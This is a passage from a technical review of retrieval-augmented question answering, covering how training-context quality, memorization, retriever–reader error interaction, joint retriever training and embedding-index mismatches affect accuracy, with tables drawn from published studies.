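Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, varied the amount of irrelevant text in the context while always keeping some evidence there. Their reader was Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which joins the question to each passage and encodes each pair separately. A decoder then writes one answer from all the encoded passages, and their order makes no difference.

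Akimoto and colleagues controlled context quality separately from context quantity, the number of passages. A passage counted as relevant if it contained the reference answer and a separate question-answering model could get the answer from it, and as irrelevant if it didn't contain the answer. They discarded passages that met neither definition. All the passages came from DPR's top 100 results, so the irrelevant ones were often still related to the question.

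The table gives exact match scores on 2,589 Natural Questions items, averaged over three training runs. Every context had ten passages.

| Relevant passages in training | Tested with 1 in 10 | Tested with 2 in 10 | Tested with 3 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69.8 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| 2 in 10 | 65.0 | 85.5 | 92.2 |
| 3 in 10 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 93.0 |

In each column, the reader whose training matched the test scored best. Relying too much on the retrieved passages hurt performance more than relying on them too little. When one passage in ten was relevant, the reader trained with three relevant passages in ten scored 15.9 points below the matched reader. When three in ten were relevant, the reader trained with one scored only 4.4 points below the matched reader.

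Larger mismatches show the same pattern. On contexts with one relevant passage among 60, the reader trained on three relevant passages in ten scored 10.6, while a reader trained on one in 60 scored 55.9. On contexts with three in ten, the reader trained on one in 60 scored 77.4, while the matched reader scored 93.0.

Part of this asymmetry is a ceiling effect, because a reader that already gets 93% right has few points to lose. In the ten-passage tests, either mismatch increased the number of wrong answers by 50 to 65%. Too much trust is still the greater risk for an operator who counts wrong answers, because most of them occur when the context is poor.

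The results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, are more lopsided. One reader was trained only on relevant passages, so it had no training in separating good passages from bad ones. When only one passage in ten was relevant, it scored 18.0, compared with 70.9 for the reader trained on that mix. When all ten passages were relevant, the reader trained on one in ten scored 99.2, slightly above the 98.8 of the reader trained only on relevant passages.

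Akimoto and colleagues also trained a reader on an equal mixture of the three context qualities in the table. It came within 2.3 points of the matched reader in every column and scored 81.2 on the whole mixture, the highest of any reader. Two other readers scored 81.0 and 81.1, so this is weak evidence for their conclusion that readers become fitted to the whole distribution of context qualities. On TriviaQA, a reader trained only on the poorest contexts beat the one trained on the full mixture by 90.6 to 89.7.

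Context quantity generally mattered less than quality, but it could still make a large difference. Two readers were trained on contexts in which half of the passages were relevant, one with two passages per question and the other with four. On Natural Questions contexts with one relevant passage and 20 irrelevant ones, they scored 48.2 and 20.7 respectively. Akimoto and colleagues suggest that labelling errors may be responsible, since a single wrong label greatly changes the quality of a very short context.

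### Where the attention goes

These readers differed in how they distributed cross-attention, the weights that determine how much the decoder draws on each part of the encoded passages. Akimoto and colleagues added up the weights for each passage. With three relevant passages among 60, a decoder that ignored relevance would give the relevant ones 5% of its attention. In the first of the twelve layers, all the readers were close to 5%. At layer 9, the relevant passages received 21.8% from the reader trained on one in ten, 15.1% from the one trained on two and 11.3% from the one trained on three.

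Training on poor context made the reader more selective. This helps when evidence is rare, but Akimoto and colleagues suspect that it also makes the reader overlook useful passages when many are relevant, which would explain its lower scores on good context.

One experiment tested whether attention caused the differences in accuracy by forcing every reader to divide its attention between relevant and irrelevant passages in the same ratio. The readers' scores moved closer together, so attention explains at least part of the effect. The experiment requires labels showing which passages are relevant, and a deployed system does not have them.

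Their practical correction does without those labels. If a_i is the total attention that passage i receives, the corrected share is

$$w_i=\frac{a_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j a_j^{1/T}}$$

T is a temperature that an engineer sets after training, without changing the reader's weights. A value of 1 changes nothing, a higher value spreads attention more evenly, and a lower one concentrates it. For example, suppose three passages receive attention shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Setting T to 2 changes the shares to about 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, while setting it to 0.5 changes them to about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09.

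Akimoto and colleagues tried seven temperatures on half of the test questions, kept the best one and measured its effect on the other half. They used contexts with three relevant passages among 10, 25 or 60. The correction raised the scores of mismatched readers and reduced the differences due to training. Readers trained on poorer context needed higher temperatures, as expected from the attention results.

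Choosing the temperature still requires questions with known answers from the deployment environment. The method also applies the same temperature to every question, even though a real system may return eight relevant passages for one question and none for the next.

### Do newer language models behave the same way?

Akimoto and colleagues used FiD, an older design, built on T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters. They acknowledge that larger models or other designs might behave differently. Most current language models read the question and passages as one continuous prompt and have no separate cross-attention over passages, so the correction would need redesigning for them.

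Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, offer a less controlled test on larger models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with different kinds of document, then tested each on the top five passages from Contriever. Two of their training sets are especially useful here. One used the retriever's top result, right or wrong. The other used a passage containing the answer whenever the top 20 results included one, and otherwise the top result. The table shows average exact match over four question sets:

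| Model | Trained on the top result | Trained on answer passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3 | 49.2 | 46.0 |

Training on cleaner documents than the model would later receive still lowered its score by two to three points. This drop is far smaller than the largest ones for T5-base, but the mismatch was also milder.

Ding and colleagues argue that the choice of training documents matters less as models improve. On TriviaQA, the gap between the best and worst of four training strategies fell from 14.65% to 4.36% with more capable models. The gap in the table above, however, was nearly the same for both models on three of the question sets, and it grew from 1.8 points to 5.8 on WebQuestions. The general trend may be real, but these results don't show that newer readers are free of the problem.

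Model size complicates the picture further. On HotpotQA, models with up to three billion parameters did better after training on answer passages than on randomly chosen search results, and larger models did better with the random results. T5-base is smaller than any of these, yet clean training contexts hurt it badly. A likely reason is that a single random search result often contains no evidence at all, while Akimoto and colleagues always supplied at least one relevant passage. A small model may learn to read only if there is something to find. (Several training methods deliberately use mixed or irrelevant documents, with results that depend on the mixture.)

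Readers can also become fitted to a particular kind of irrelevant passage. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) trained Gemma-2-9B to answer Natural Questions from passages retrieved by either BM25 or the dense retriever E5, then tested the trained readers with new retrievers. The reader trained with BM25 did better with Contriever, and the one trained with E5 did better with BGE, probably because similar retrievers make similar mistakes. General-purpose models in the same work also struggled more with E5's irrelevant passages than with BM25's, because a stronger retriever's mistakes look more convincing, so two contexts of the same quality can differ in difficulty.

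In that work, Gemma readers trained on 40 passages per question did best across the range of context lengths tested, ahead of those trained on 10 or 20. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and are small compared with the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effect in the larger models remains uncertain.

### The retriever knows the training questions

A pipeline can create a mismatch between training and deployment retrieval even if the corpus, users and software never change. Developers usually prepare a reader's training data by running the retriever on the training questions. If the retriever was trained on those same questions, it finds better passages for them than for new ones. The reader then becomes fitted to better passages than it will receive in deployment.

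Hofstätter, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FiD-Light*, measured the gap while building a faster version of FiD. They fine-tuned a dense retriever on seven tasks, using different learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights. They then compared recall at 40 on training questions and new ones. These are the TriviaQA results:

| Learning rate | Recall on new questions | Recall on training questions |
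|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 66% | 72% |
| 0.001 | 64% | 65% |

(The last column follows from the relative gaps in the paper, such as 39% for the highest rate, read as a share of recall on new questions.)

Retrievers trained with learning rates of 0.05 and 0.005 perform equally well on new questions. But with the 0.05 retriever, a reader would have evidence for 88% of its training questions and only 66% of the questions in use. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore chose 0.005.

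They did not train readers on both sets of results, so it is unknown how much the larger gap hurts performance. Another of their experiments suggests that the harm may be modest. They inserted every known relevant passage into the reader's training contexts but left the test contexts unchanged. The score, which counts an answer only if the system also puts the right sources at the top of its list, fell from 41.4 to 40.3 on Natural Questions, rose from 24.1 to 25.7 on HotpotQA, and barely changed on TriviaQA.

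This is consistent with the results of Akimoto and colleagues. Hofstätter and colleagues used contexts of up to 40 passages, and most questions had only one or two known relevant passages. Adding a missing passage supplied the evidence, but the reader still had to pick it out from dozens of others.

*FiD-Light* also provides direct evidence that a reader learns how many relevant passages to expect. The reader had to list the numbers of the relevant passages before writing each answer. On new questions, its list lengths closely matched those in training. The training lists were sometimes too short because they omitted relevant passages that the retriever had missed. On TriviaQA and FEVER, the reader listed three passages less often than it should have.

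Hofstätter and colleagues partly corrected for this by moving the listed passages to the top of the search results and keeping the others below. In one version of the system, this raised the TriviaQA score from 32.1 to 37.6 when they counted whole documents as sources.

Some developers try to prevent a mismatch by using the same retrieval pipeline in training and in use. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) adds to each training question the top four chunks from the pipeline that the model will use later, and concludes that the two distributions of context match. This follows if the retriever was not trained on those questions. If it was, the pipeline can still produce better context in training than in use. A developer can avoid this by splitting the questions in two, training a retriever on each half, and using each retriever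 to prepare the reader's context for the other half.

### Learning to answer from memory

If the passages often contain no evidence, selective attention doesn't help. The reader can then lower its training loss only by producing answers from its parameters, and it may keep doing so when better passages arrive. (Search agents rewarded for correct guesses can learn a similar habit.)

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained T5 readers on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. They then took questions that a reader answered correctly from a gold passage, replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, and asked the question again. In one example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917, and the reader still answered "Germany".

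Let p_o be the share of questions on which the reader gives the original answer, and p_s the share on which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

In one set of results, the reader gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so the ratio was 17/(17 + 47), or 27%. The ratio excludes the remaining 36% of cases, in which the reader gave some other answer. Most of these were new errors caused by the altered passage.

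Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval quality by training separate readers on passages from different positions in the search results. Readers answered from memory more often when a smaller share of their training passages contained the answer, and those trained on gold passages did so least. All the readers were tested on the same altered gold passages, so the difference came from training.

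Larger readers also relied more on memory. On questions from the training set and similar ones, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

Much of this "memory" consisted of answers from fine-tuning. For one reader, the ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers also appeared in the training set, 1.5% on the other test questions, and 9.3% on news questions from NewsQA. A reader deployed on an entirely new subject may therefore have few relevant answers to repeat. The risk of repeating a remembered answer is greater when users keep asking the same questions and the facts have changed.

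Longpre and colleagues reduced the habit by adding altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. The added examples were a quarter the size of the original training set. The ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9% on familiar answers, and exact match on unaltered NewsQA passages rose from 21.4 to 25.8. On the training questions, exact match fell from 70.9 to 64.9, as one would expect if some of the earlier correct answers had come from memory.

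### More passages, less memory

Training with a single passage is unusual, and it makes missing evidence much more common. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with FiD readers trained on up to 100 passages, replacing the answer in every passage that mentioned it. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Passages in training | Contexts that contain the answer | Memorization ratio, same number in test | Memorization ratio, one passage in test |
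|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The readers in the last column were all tested with a single passage, yet those trained on larger contexts rarely answered from memory, because what they had learned in training carried over. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 34.8% for the reader trained on one passage. For the reader trained on 100, it was 8.5% when tested on 100 passages and 13.3% when tested on one.

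Larger contexts contain the answer more often, but a smaller share of their passages are relevant. In the experiments with 100 passages, only about 17 mentioned the answer. So reliance on memory fell even though context quality was low. This suggests that reliance on memory depends more on whether the evidence is present than on how much irrelevant text surrounds it. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each row covers only questions that the reader in that row had answered correctly.

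Missing evidence can also stop a system from learning to use retrieval. *Hierarchical Embedding Fusion for Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) reports that joint training on randomly sampled context improved a code-writing system by only 1.2 points, while switching to context filtered for usefulness added 12.9. The paper attributes the small gain to a weak training signal when most of the retrieved code is irrelevant.

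### Memory and documents in current models

A general-purpose language model may have had no retrieval training, but its other training still affects how it uses documents. Recent tests suggest that such models usually follow a well-written passage. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Xie and colleagues found that models followed fluent counter-evidence 96% of the time. By contrast, Longpre and colleagues' substitutions often produced implausible text, so rejecting it was sometimes reasonable.

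*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models rejected short, unsupported false statements more often than their base versions did. But when the falsehood came in a coherent passage with apparent evidence, both kinds of model accepted it in 88 to 100% of cases. The greater danger for a deployed reader may therefore be too much trust in a polished but wrong document.

Further fine-tuning can make a model rely more on memory again, even with good retrieval. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that training on questions whose answers a model already knows makes it rely more on its parameters. A model learns little about reading from a gold passage if it can answer without it. This is a particular concern with old public question sets, since a current model probably knows many of the answers.

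Training on text with some inconsistencies can prepare a model better than training on perfectly consistent text. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) trained models on synthetic biographies so that every fact could be controlled. The models learned to use both their memory and the document they were given well only when the training documents repeated facts, sometimes contradicted themselves, and covered some facts much more often than others. They then relied on memory for facts they were confident about and on the document for less familiar ones.

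An operator cannot easily predict from a model's size or type how much it will rely on memory rather than the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on questions such as the capitals of countries, with contradictory statements in the prompt. Larger models tended to favour memory, as in Longpre and colleagues' results, but model families varied widely, and training after the base stage increased reliance on memory in some cases and reduced it in others. Rewording the question alone could change reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, so a useful test has to use the deployed system's prompt.

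## How retriever and reader errors combine

A change of environment can make the retriever miss evidence and also make the reader worse at using what it receives. A simple formula separates the two effects. Let r be the chance that the retrieved passages contain the evidence, a the reader's accuracy when they do, and b its accuracy when they don't. Overall accuracy is then

$$A=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

Here is an invented example:

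| Situation | r | a | b | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Only the retriever gets worse | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Only the reader gets worse | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Both get worse | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The retriever accounts for a loss of 18 points, the reader for 10, and the two together for 28. The losses add up exactly only because a and b fall by the same amount here.

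Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the needed document, a the reader's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest. Each extra point of r then adds a − b points to overall accuracy. If b is 0.15, restoring r from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 18 points when a is 0.75, but only 6 points when a has fallen to 0.35. Better retrieval therefore helps less when the reader makes poor use of its documents.

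The formula's main omission is that distractors change both a and b. A reader may copy a wrong answer from a distractor even when the evidence is in its context. When the evidence is missing, a distractor may mislead a reader that would otherwise have answered correctly from memory. A new retriever can therefore find the evidence as often as the old one and still lower accuracy, because the distractors it retrieves are more likely to mislead the reader.

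The formula also treats all questions alike. If a better retriever finds evidence mainly for harder questions, *a* falls although the reader hasn't changed. For a question that needs three documents, the retriever may find only some of them, so "retrieved" is not a yes-or-no outcome. *r* can also depend on the reader if the reader can request another search. In *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026), a product paper about a memory search engine, a stronger reader judged its evidence insufficient more than twice as often as a weaker one, so it answered from 40% more material.

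### When a stays constant and when it falls

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) reports experiments that can be used to test the formula. The experiments used 500 SQuAD questions and one small reader, FLAN-T5-base. Some runs replaced a share of the retrieved passages with random ones, and others changed the number of passages retrieved. The last column of the table below gives exact match divided by the share of contexts containing the answer. This ratio approximates a if b is close to zero, which is plausible because the reader was prompted to reply "NOT_FOUND" when the answer was missing.

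| Retrieval | Answer in context | Exact match | Approximate a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random passages | 67.2% | 42.1 | 0.63 |
| 20% random passages | 60.4% | 37.3 | 0.62 |
| 30% random passages | 54.1% | 33.9 | 0.63 |
| 2 passages | 69.9% | 45.5 | 0.65 |
| 3 passages | 74.9% | 48.1 | 0.64 |
| 4 passages | 77.8% | 40.8 | 0.52 |
| 5 passages | 79.6% | 36.7 | 0.46 |

Replacing passages with random ones lowered *r* but barely changed *a*, probably because random passages are rarely convincing. Retrieving more passages raised *r*, but with more than three passages, *a* fell so much that accuracy dropped.

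Truncation may explain the result better than Muthyam's suggestion that the longer contexts overloaded or distracted the reader. The system cut the reader's input at 512 tokens and placed the question after the passages, so a long context could push the question past the limit. Distraction can't easily explain why, with passages of up to 140 tokens, exact match was 26.0 for four passages and 45.4 for five. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about distractors, but it shows how an ordinary setting can cancel out an improvement in retrieval.

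Splitting the documents into 80-token pieces and discarding very short pieces removed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions before the search began, compared with 3 for 140-token pieces.

### A Wikipedia-trained system on seven datasets

Dua and colleagues, whose test for types of shift is described earlier, also measured how well a complete retriever-reader system answers questions outside its training domain. They trained a Fusion-in-Decoder reader on Wikipedia questions, including fill-in-the-blank ones, and gave it BM25's top 100 passages from each target corpus. For comparison, they trained other readers on the target questions, with either BM25's passages or gold passages.

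The first column of figures below shows how often BM25's top 100 results contained the answer or, for COLIEE's yes-or-no questions, the correct passage. The remaining figures are F1 scores.

| Dataset | Evidence found by BM25 | Wikipedia-trained reader | Target-trained reader | Target-trained reader, gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 62.1% | 38.9 | 55.9 | 84.1 |
| CliCR | 45.1% | 6.1 | 34.5 | 51.2 |
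| Quasar-S | 83.1% | 11.1 | 61.8 | – |
| Quasar-T | 70.5% | 34.9 | 54.5 | – |
| NewsQA | 51.3% | 6.4 | 30.6 | 65.2 |
| SearchQA | 70.8% | 34.6 | 60.3 | – |
| COLIEE | 82.6% | 46.8 | 56.9 | 62.7 |

(Three datasets have no annotated gold passages. The paper labels the two target-trained readers inconsistently, and the assignment here follows its remark about those three datasets. Its figures for the Wikipedia-trained reader also vary, with 45.3 for BioASQ and 18.5 for NewsQA elsewhere.)

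The reader often answered poorly even when retrieval scores were high. On Natural Questions, BM25 found the answer for 78.1% of questions and the reader scored about 46. On Quasar-S, BM25 did slightly better, but the reader scored 11.1. On COLIEE, the reader scored below 51, the score for always giving the more common answer.

On the four datasets with gold passages, the Wikipedia-trained reader averaged 24.6. Training a reader on the target questions raised this to 44.5 with BM25's passages and 65.8 with gold ones, so the reader and retriever seem to have contributed about equally to the drop in performance. Some of the reader's gain may come from learning common answers and the expected format rather than from reading better. Quasar-S, for example, expects answers written like Stack Overflow tags, such as "linear-programming".

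Dua and colleagues also checked whether the retrieved passages contained evidence for the answer. They took 50 wrong answers per dataset where a retrieved passage included the correct answer string. In about 65% of these cases, the passage did not answer the question. For example, for a question about the name of the president's office in the White House, the retrieved passage only mentioned a tunnel connecting the Oval Office to the East Wing.

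This sample contained only wrong answers, so 65% is not the error rate for all retrieved passages. It can still give a rough correction for r on Quasar-S if we treat F1 as the share of correct answers and assume that the 65% applies there. About 72% of questions then had the answer string in their passages but were answered wrongly, and 65% of those, or about 47% of all questions, had no real evidence. Removing them lowers r from 0.83 to 0.36 and raises a from 0.13 to 0.31, which makes the retriever look much worse and the reader somewhat better. But the target-trained reader scored 61.8 with passages from the same retriever, although the corrected r implies that only 36% of questions had real evidence. Either the 65% is too high for Quasar-S, or that reader learned to guess answers from passages that only mention them.

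In another experiment, Dua and colleagues gave the Wikipedia-trained reader passages from either Wikipedia or the target corpus. Searching Stack Overflow instead of Wikipedia raised F1 on Quasar-S only from 10.7 to 15.0. On COLIEE, F1 was 47.7 whether the passages came from Wikipedia or the relevant Japanese statutes. The target corpus helped most on NewsQA, where F1 rose from 6.3 to 18.6.

Han, Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *RobustQA* that adaptation methods improved results in new domains, but training on the domain itself still worked significantly better.

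### Why better retrieval may not help

Later comparisons also found that the benefit of a better retriever depends on the reader and the questions. In one *RAGGED* (2024) test with five passages, replacing BM25 with ColBERT raised F1 by an average of nine points across readers. On questions that require several documents, ColBERT's recall was 15 points higher than BM25's, but answers improved much less. *RAGGED* attributes the smaller gain to readers' difficulty combining facts, which corresponds to a low *a* in the formula.

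*RAGGED* reports that in a specialist domain, a small improvement in retrieval could produce a larger improvement in answers, perhaps because the reader models had less knowledge of the subject. That would lower b, the reader's accuracy when retrieval fails, and make successful retrieval more valuable. But a − b, the accuracy gained when retrieval succeeds, can't exceed 1, so each added point of recall can add at most one point of accuracy. If answers improved by more points than recall did, the new passages must also have been easier to use.

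The best retriever can differ even between similar readers. On a set of multi-document questions in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), dense retrieval worked best for Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-14B, while combining dense and word-matching retrieval worked best for Qwen3-14B.

Perfect retrieval doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested nine readers on questions about finance, economics and public policy. They supplied the correct passages and altered only the wording of the questions, for instance by adding typos or irrelevant information. The readers scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The grading was fairly strict, since an answer had to match the reference or be very close to it in meaning.

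*RARE* tested readers on passages from three embedding models, and their scores ranged from 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.60 for Qwen3-14B. Larger readers didn't always score higher, since GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.35 and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.57. The scores aren't plain accuracy, because a reader also gets credit for declining when neither it nor the passages have the answer. These results support only the part of the argument that the reader alone can make a large difference, because *RARE* doesn't compare better and worse retrievers.

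### Fitting the retriever to the reader

If the retriever and reader work poorly together, a developer can train one to suit the other. Three well-known systems use the reader to determine which documents the retriever should rank higher. This method needs questions with correct answers, or text with known continuations, but no labelled passages.

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, retrieve the top documents for an input and measure u_i, the probability that the reader writes the correct output after seeing document i. They turn these probabilities into target weights:

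$$w_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\beta)}$$

Training then moves the retriever's probabilities towards these weights. The temperature β controls how strongly the weights favour the best document. At the paper's value of 0.1, if the correct output has a probability of 0.6 with one document and 0.2 with each of two others, the documents receive weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The reader stays frozen, so the method also works with commercial models that expose only output probabilities.

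Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained the retriever and reader of *Atlas* jointly, first on unlabelled text and then on a task. They compared four signals from the reader for training the retriever: its attention to each document, the probability of the answer summed over documents, the probability of the answer given each document alone, and the drop in the answer's probability when one document is removed. No signal was consistently best. Over three tasks with 64 training examples each, joint pretraining gave average scores of 43.0 to 45.7, compared with 42.2 when the retriever stayed fixed during pretraining and 30.0 without this pretraining stage. Most of the benefit of pretraining therefore seems to come from the reader learning to use documents. With 1,024 examples, joint pretraining had almost no advantage over keeping the retriever fixed.

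In *RA-DIT*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tune the reader and retriever in separate steps. They train the reader to answer with retrieved text in its prompt, including wrong text, and train the retriever with a target like *REPLUG*'s. Each step improved results, and combining them improved results further. On four benchmarks, the 65-billion-parameter system averaged 49.1, compared with 45.1 for an untuned reader and retriever. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap was smaller, at 51.8 compared with 51.1.

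As with the original RAG training, the retriever may learn only what helps one reader on the training data. A document may raise the probability of the right answer just by containing its words, as the tunnel passage might. If the reader can already answer a question without documents, it may give the right answer a probability of 0.9 whichever document it receives. The target then treats all the documents as equally good, and the retriever learns nothing about evidence from that question. When both parts train together, the reader also adapts to the documents the retriever tends to return, and a good joint score doesn't show how either part would perform if the other were replaced.

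### Replacing one component

A direct test of this risk would train two retriever-reader pairs, each jointly, and then swap their retrievers. In their comparison with BM25, Lewis and colleagues trained each model with the same retriever they tested it with. Their result shows which retriever works better when used for both training and testing, but it does not measure the effect of replacing a retriever after training.

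Shi and colleagues fitted a retriever to GPT-3 Curie, then used it with other models. Retrieval improved Curie's prediction of text from the Pile, a large mixed collection, by 3.4% before fitting and 6.8% after. For seven other GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, fitting the retriever to Curie raised the improvement by an average of 2.8 percentage points, so most of the benefit remained when the reader changed. However, these models are closely related, and the retriever's training text also came from the Pile, so some of the gain may reflect training on similar text rather than document preferences shared by the models.

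The benefit was smaller for Codex, which answered questions using Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, adding the original retriever raised Codex's score from 40.6 to 44.7, and using the fitted version instead raised it to 45.5.

In *Augmentation-Adapted Retriever Improves Generalization of Language Models as Generic Plug-In*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2023) fitted a retriever to a reader with 250 million parameters and used it with readers of up to 175 billion. Fitting the retriever to the target reader instead did not significantly improve accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Yu and colleagues found that different readers prefer overlapping sets of documents, especially readers of similar capacity. They also mixed human-labelled documents into the training data, which may have kept the retriever from becoming too specialised.

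Replacing the retriever has given mixed results. The Gemma readers described earlier did better when the new retriever resembled the one from training. *KiRAG* (2025), a system that retrieves in several steps, produced results consistent with its original ones when E5 was replaced with BGE and the other components were unchanged. E5 and BGE are both general-purpose dense retrievers, so this was a fairly mild change.

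Changing how the system arranges the evidence can do more damage. *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support* (2026) reports that readers trained on contexts with the supporting passages placed first performed much worse when given the raw context. Readers trained on raw context sometimes improved when the supporting passages came first. A developer who trains a reader with a good re-ranker and later removes the re-ranker to save time may therefore end up with a worse reader than one trained without it.

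Izacard and colleagues pretrained versions of *Atlas* on Wikipedia text with an index of either Wikipedia or general web pages, then fine-tuned both with a Wikipedia index. With 64 fine-tuning examples, the Wikipedia version scored 42.7 on Natural Questions and the web version scored 32.9. With 1,024 examples, the gap was still seven points. But the web version did better on the fact-checking task FEVER with 64 examples. Izacard and colleagues suspect that the web index supplied less relevant documents for Wikipedia text, so the reader learned to use them less. They also point out that Wikipedia may be a better source for these tasks.

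### New queries and old document vectors

An operator who updates the embedding model but keeps the old index compares query vectors from the new model with document vectors from the old one. The dot product of these vectors is meaningful only if both models use compatible coordinates.

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the old model encodes a query as (1, 0), the right passage as (1, 0) and a wrong passage as (0, 1), so the passages score 1 and 0. A new model rotates everything by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The scores are still 1 and 0, so the new model is exactly as good as the old one. But if the system compares the new query vector with the old passage vectors, the right passage scores 0 and the wrong one scores 1.

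If the two versions produce vectors of different lengths, the search usually fails with an error. If the lengths match, the system keeps returning passages, and r may collapse without warning. Subtracting the same vector from every query can't undo a rotation, because a rotation moves each query in a different direction. A partly rebuilt index has a similar problem, since scores from its old and new parts are not comparable.

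The same mismatch builds up during joint training, because each update to the document encoder leaves the stored vectors slightly more out of date. Shi and colleagues re-encoded their documents every 3,000 training steps. Izacard and colleagues estimate that refreshing 37 million passages every 1,000 steps adds about 30% to the computation needed for training, and they consider two remedies that need less.

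One is to retrieve extra documents with the old index, encode those again with the current model and re-order them. With ten times as many documents as the reader needs, this adds about 10% to the cost, but it can't recover a document that the old index ranks too low. The other remedy is to freeze the document encoder and train only the query encoder, as Lewis and colleagues did. These are the average scores on three tasks:

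| Method during fine-tuning | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the whole index | 44.1 | 51.7 |
| Re-order the top 100 | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| Train only the query encoder | 45.7 | 51.0 |
| Leave the retriever fixed | 41.1 | 48.3 |

Training only the query encoder works, even though it no longer matches the document encoder, because it learns against the stored vectors. Lin and colleagues also updated only the query encoder, since tuning both made their results worse. An off-the-shelf replacement has not been trained against the operator's index. The safe way to upgrade is to build a complete second index with the new model and keep using the old query encoder until that index is ready. An operator who can't build a second index can search with the old model, then use the new one to encode and re-order the top results, so that every comparison uses vectors from the same version.

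## Adapting the retriever to the deployment corpus

Before building a new index, an operator can train the retriever for the corpus. Some training methods use no deployment data, so they can be applied before the deployment corpus is known. Others need the corpus documents, which every operator has, and a few also need questions paired with a correct passage or answer. An operator can also leave the retriever unchanged and modify the query at search time.

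### Training before the corpus is known

The simplest preparation is to train on varied data, as current general-purpose retrievers already do. Both the queries and the documents can be varied. *The Wisdom of Many Queries* (2026) trains retrievers on many different machine-written queries for the same document, and reports that diverse queries help on unfamiliar datasets while high-quality queries help on the training dataset. Machine-written queries can also replace real ones. In *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced the Bing queries for 10,000 MS MARCO passages with machine-written ones. The resulting retriever averaged 42.9 nDCG@10 on BEIR, compared with 42.2 for one trained on the real queries.

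Distributionally robust training keeps the same data but changes how much each part counts. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare kinds of query have little influence. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *COCO-DR*, sort the MS MARCO queries into 50 clusters of similar queries and give each cluster its own weight. If ℓ_i is the contrastive loss on cluster i, training minimises

$$L=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\omega_i\,\ell_i,\qquad \alpha_i\propto\ell_i^{\,\beta}$$

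The factor α_i favours clusters that the retriever handles badly. With β at 0.25, as in the paper, a cluster with 16 times the loss of another gets twice the weight. The factor ω_i favours clusters whose lessons also help other clusters, and training updates it at each step t:

$$\omega_i^{(t)}\propto\omega_i^{(t-1)}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j(\ell_i\ell_j)^{\beta}\,\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_j\right)$$

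The gradient ∇ℓ_i measures how changes to the retriever's parameters affect the loss on cluster i. If the gradients of two clusters point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive, and a training step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. A cluster of garbled queries may have a high loss but still get a small weight ω_i, because training on it does not lower the loss on other clusters. The constant τ controls how fast the weights change.

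This method relies on rare training queries resembling common queries in deployment. For example, the closest MS MARCO query to "does SARS-CoV-2 have any subtypes" is "different types of hiv virus", and reweighting improved results for both. However, reweighting alone raised average nDCG@10 over 18 BEIR datasets only from 44.0 to 44.7. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guarantees that robustness to rare training queries carries over to new tasks.

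### Using the documents alone

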